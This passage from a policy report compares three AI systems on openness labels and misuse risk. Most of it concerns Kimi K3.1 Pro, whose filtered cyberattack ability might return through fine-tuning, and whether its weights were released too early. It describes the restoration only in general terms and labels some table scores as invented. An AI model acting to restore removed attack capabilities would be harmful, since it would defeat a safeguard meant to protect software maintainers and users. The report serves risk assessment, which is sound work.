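of tasks, more than the unfiltered model managed in one attempt. Real attempts aren't independent, since some tasks are simply too hard for the model, so the true figure would be lower. But attackers who run the weights on their own computers can usually afford to try again.

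The filter's effect on *added* harm depends on what people could already download. In the table, the score is a rough proxy for p, the share of attempts that produce a working attack. The scores of 60% and 75% are invented.

| Best score of a model that was already open | Points added without the filter | Points added with it | Share of the increase that the filter removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% (Moonshot's previous model) | 57.5 | 48 | 17% |
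| 60% | 30.5 | 21 | 31% |
| 75% | 15.5 | 6 | 61% |
| 81% | 9.5 | 0 | 100% |

The filter made little difference to the added risk measured against Moonshot's own earlier model, but it could have removed most of the added risk measured against a strong competitor. The relevant competitor is GLM-5.3, the open model that turned fixes for Firefox into working attacks, so its score on the same test is the most useful number Moonshot could have published next to its own.

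The result also shows a weakness in using filtering to prevent attacks on software. The experiments by O'Brien and colleagues removed facts about biology, which a model can't easily work out. Writing an attack on a program mostly takes programming skill, and Moonshot was training K3.1 Pro to program better, which is probably why so much of the ability survived. A developer could remove more of it only by making the model worse at programming.

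Another difference is that O'Brien and colleagues filtered the text before training began, while K3.1 Pro started from a finished base model. Unless Moonshot had also filtered the training data for K3, whatever the base model had learned about hacking was still in the weights. Someone with enough processors might restore the lost points by fine-tuning, and the version that scored 90.5% shows that the model could score higher.

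#### Whether Moonshot should have published the weights

The available evidence shows neither that K3.1 Pro gives people a credible new way to cause mass casualties nor that the model is below the limit. A score on attack-writing tasks is weak evidence of whether the model could shut down a hospital's computers. Seger and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer of a highly capable model, and Moonshot's test alone doesn't meet that burden.

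Moonshot did some things well. It measured a specific danger, acted on the result and published unflattering figures. Maier calls this unusually frank for a product launch. Moonshot also withheld the weights for about eleven days after the launch, which amounts to a short staged release. During that time people could query the model through Moonshot's service, but they couldn't fine-tune the weights privately to see how quickly the hacking ability returned.

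It would have been better to keep offering only the hosted model until an outside body had run that test and compared the result with GLM-5.3's. If K3.1 Pro was no better at hacking, further delay would have protected nobody and would have denied software maintainers a tool for finding their own flaws. If it was much better, maintainers could have had access first. This option ended on 4 November, and K3.1 Pro is now part of the baseline for the next open model.

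Kimi K3.1 Pro is not eligible as a digital public good, based on the inventory. Whether the weights should have been released depends on the estimate of added harm, and Moonshot published them before anyone had shown that the added risk was acceptable.

### The results side by side

| Step | CottonAce | Apertus | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Purpose** | Count pests offline and adapt to other regions | Build and audit applications in many languages | Write and check software privately |
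| **Inventory** | Photographs; no weights or code on the dataset page | Nearly everything, including data and intermediate weights | Weights; training data and full training code withheld |
| **Label** | None | Open Source AI with Open Data (G7), probably Class I | Weights Available AI (G7), if the terms are those of K3 |
| **DPG Standard** | Fails on weights and code | Probably fails on the licence of the web pages | Fails on data, code and probably licence |
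| **Added harm** | Close to zero | Very small | Possibly large in hacking; depends on GLM-5.3 |
| **Limit** | Far below | Far below | Not shown to be below |
| **Best form of release** | Publish everything | Publish everything | Hosted use until outside tests, then weights if the added risk is small |
| **Unofficial verdict** | Safe to open, not yet open enough | Safe and open, but probably not a digital public good | Not open enough, and released too early |
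| **Deciding step** | Inventory | Check against the Standard | Inventory for recognition, added harm for release |
| **Fact that would reverse it** | Wadhwani AI publishes the weights and code with full documentation | The DPGA accepts the licence on the collection | For release: GLM-5.3 does as well, even after fine-tuning. For recognition: no single fact |

The verdicts aren't equally secure. The Apertus verdict depends on how the DPGA interprets one clause, so a short clarification could reverse it. The CottonAce verdict depends on a decision that Wadhwani AI could easily make. Before K3.1 Pro could be recognised, Moonshot would have to publish its data and code and probably change its licence, and much of the data is likely to have the same problem as the web pages in Apertus. The verdict on releasing K3.1 Pro is much less certain, because it depends on the absence of one comparison.

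### Openness and risk as separate measurements

The DPGA would label all three systems "Ineligible", although there is a serious question about harm for only one of them. CottonAce easily passes on risk but fails on openness. Apertus passes on risk and meets every general definition of open-source AI, and fails only the DPGA's stricter rule.

None of these three systems has the opposite combination, full openness with unacceptable risk, but a small change would produce it. Suppose Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro with all its data and code, had the right to license every document, and released everything under an open licence. The model would move from the G7's lowest label to its highest and would satisfy the DPGA's licensing requirements, but it would still score 81% on the hacking test. If Moonshot also published the material it had removed, attackers would find it easier to restore the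 rest.

Suppose instead that Moonshot had brought the score back down to 33% and changed nothing else. The release would be much safer, but its label would still be Weights Available AI, because the labels describe which components people can get and on what terms, not what the components can do.

Publishing a model's weights usually increases both openness and risk, which is why people so often discuss the two as a single trade-off. But the sizes of the two effects vary widely. Publishing the weights of CottonAce would make it much more open and add almost no risk. Changing the licence on K3.1 Pro would make it more open and add little risk, since criminals would ignore the licence anyway. A reviewer who knows only the label, or only the score on a hacking test, can't distinguish these cases.
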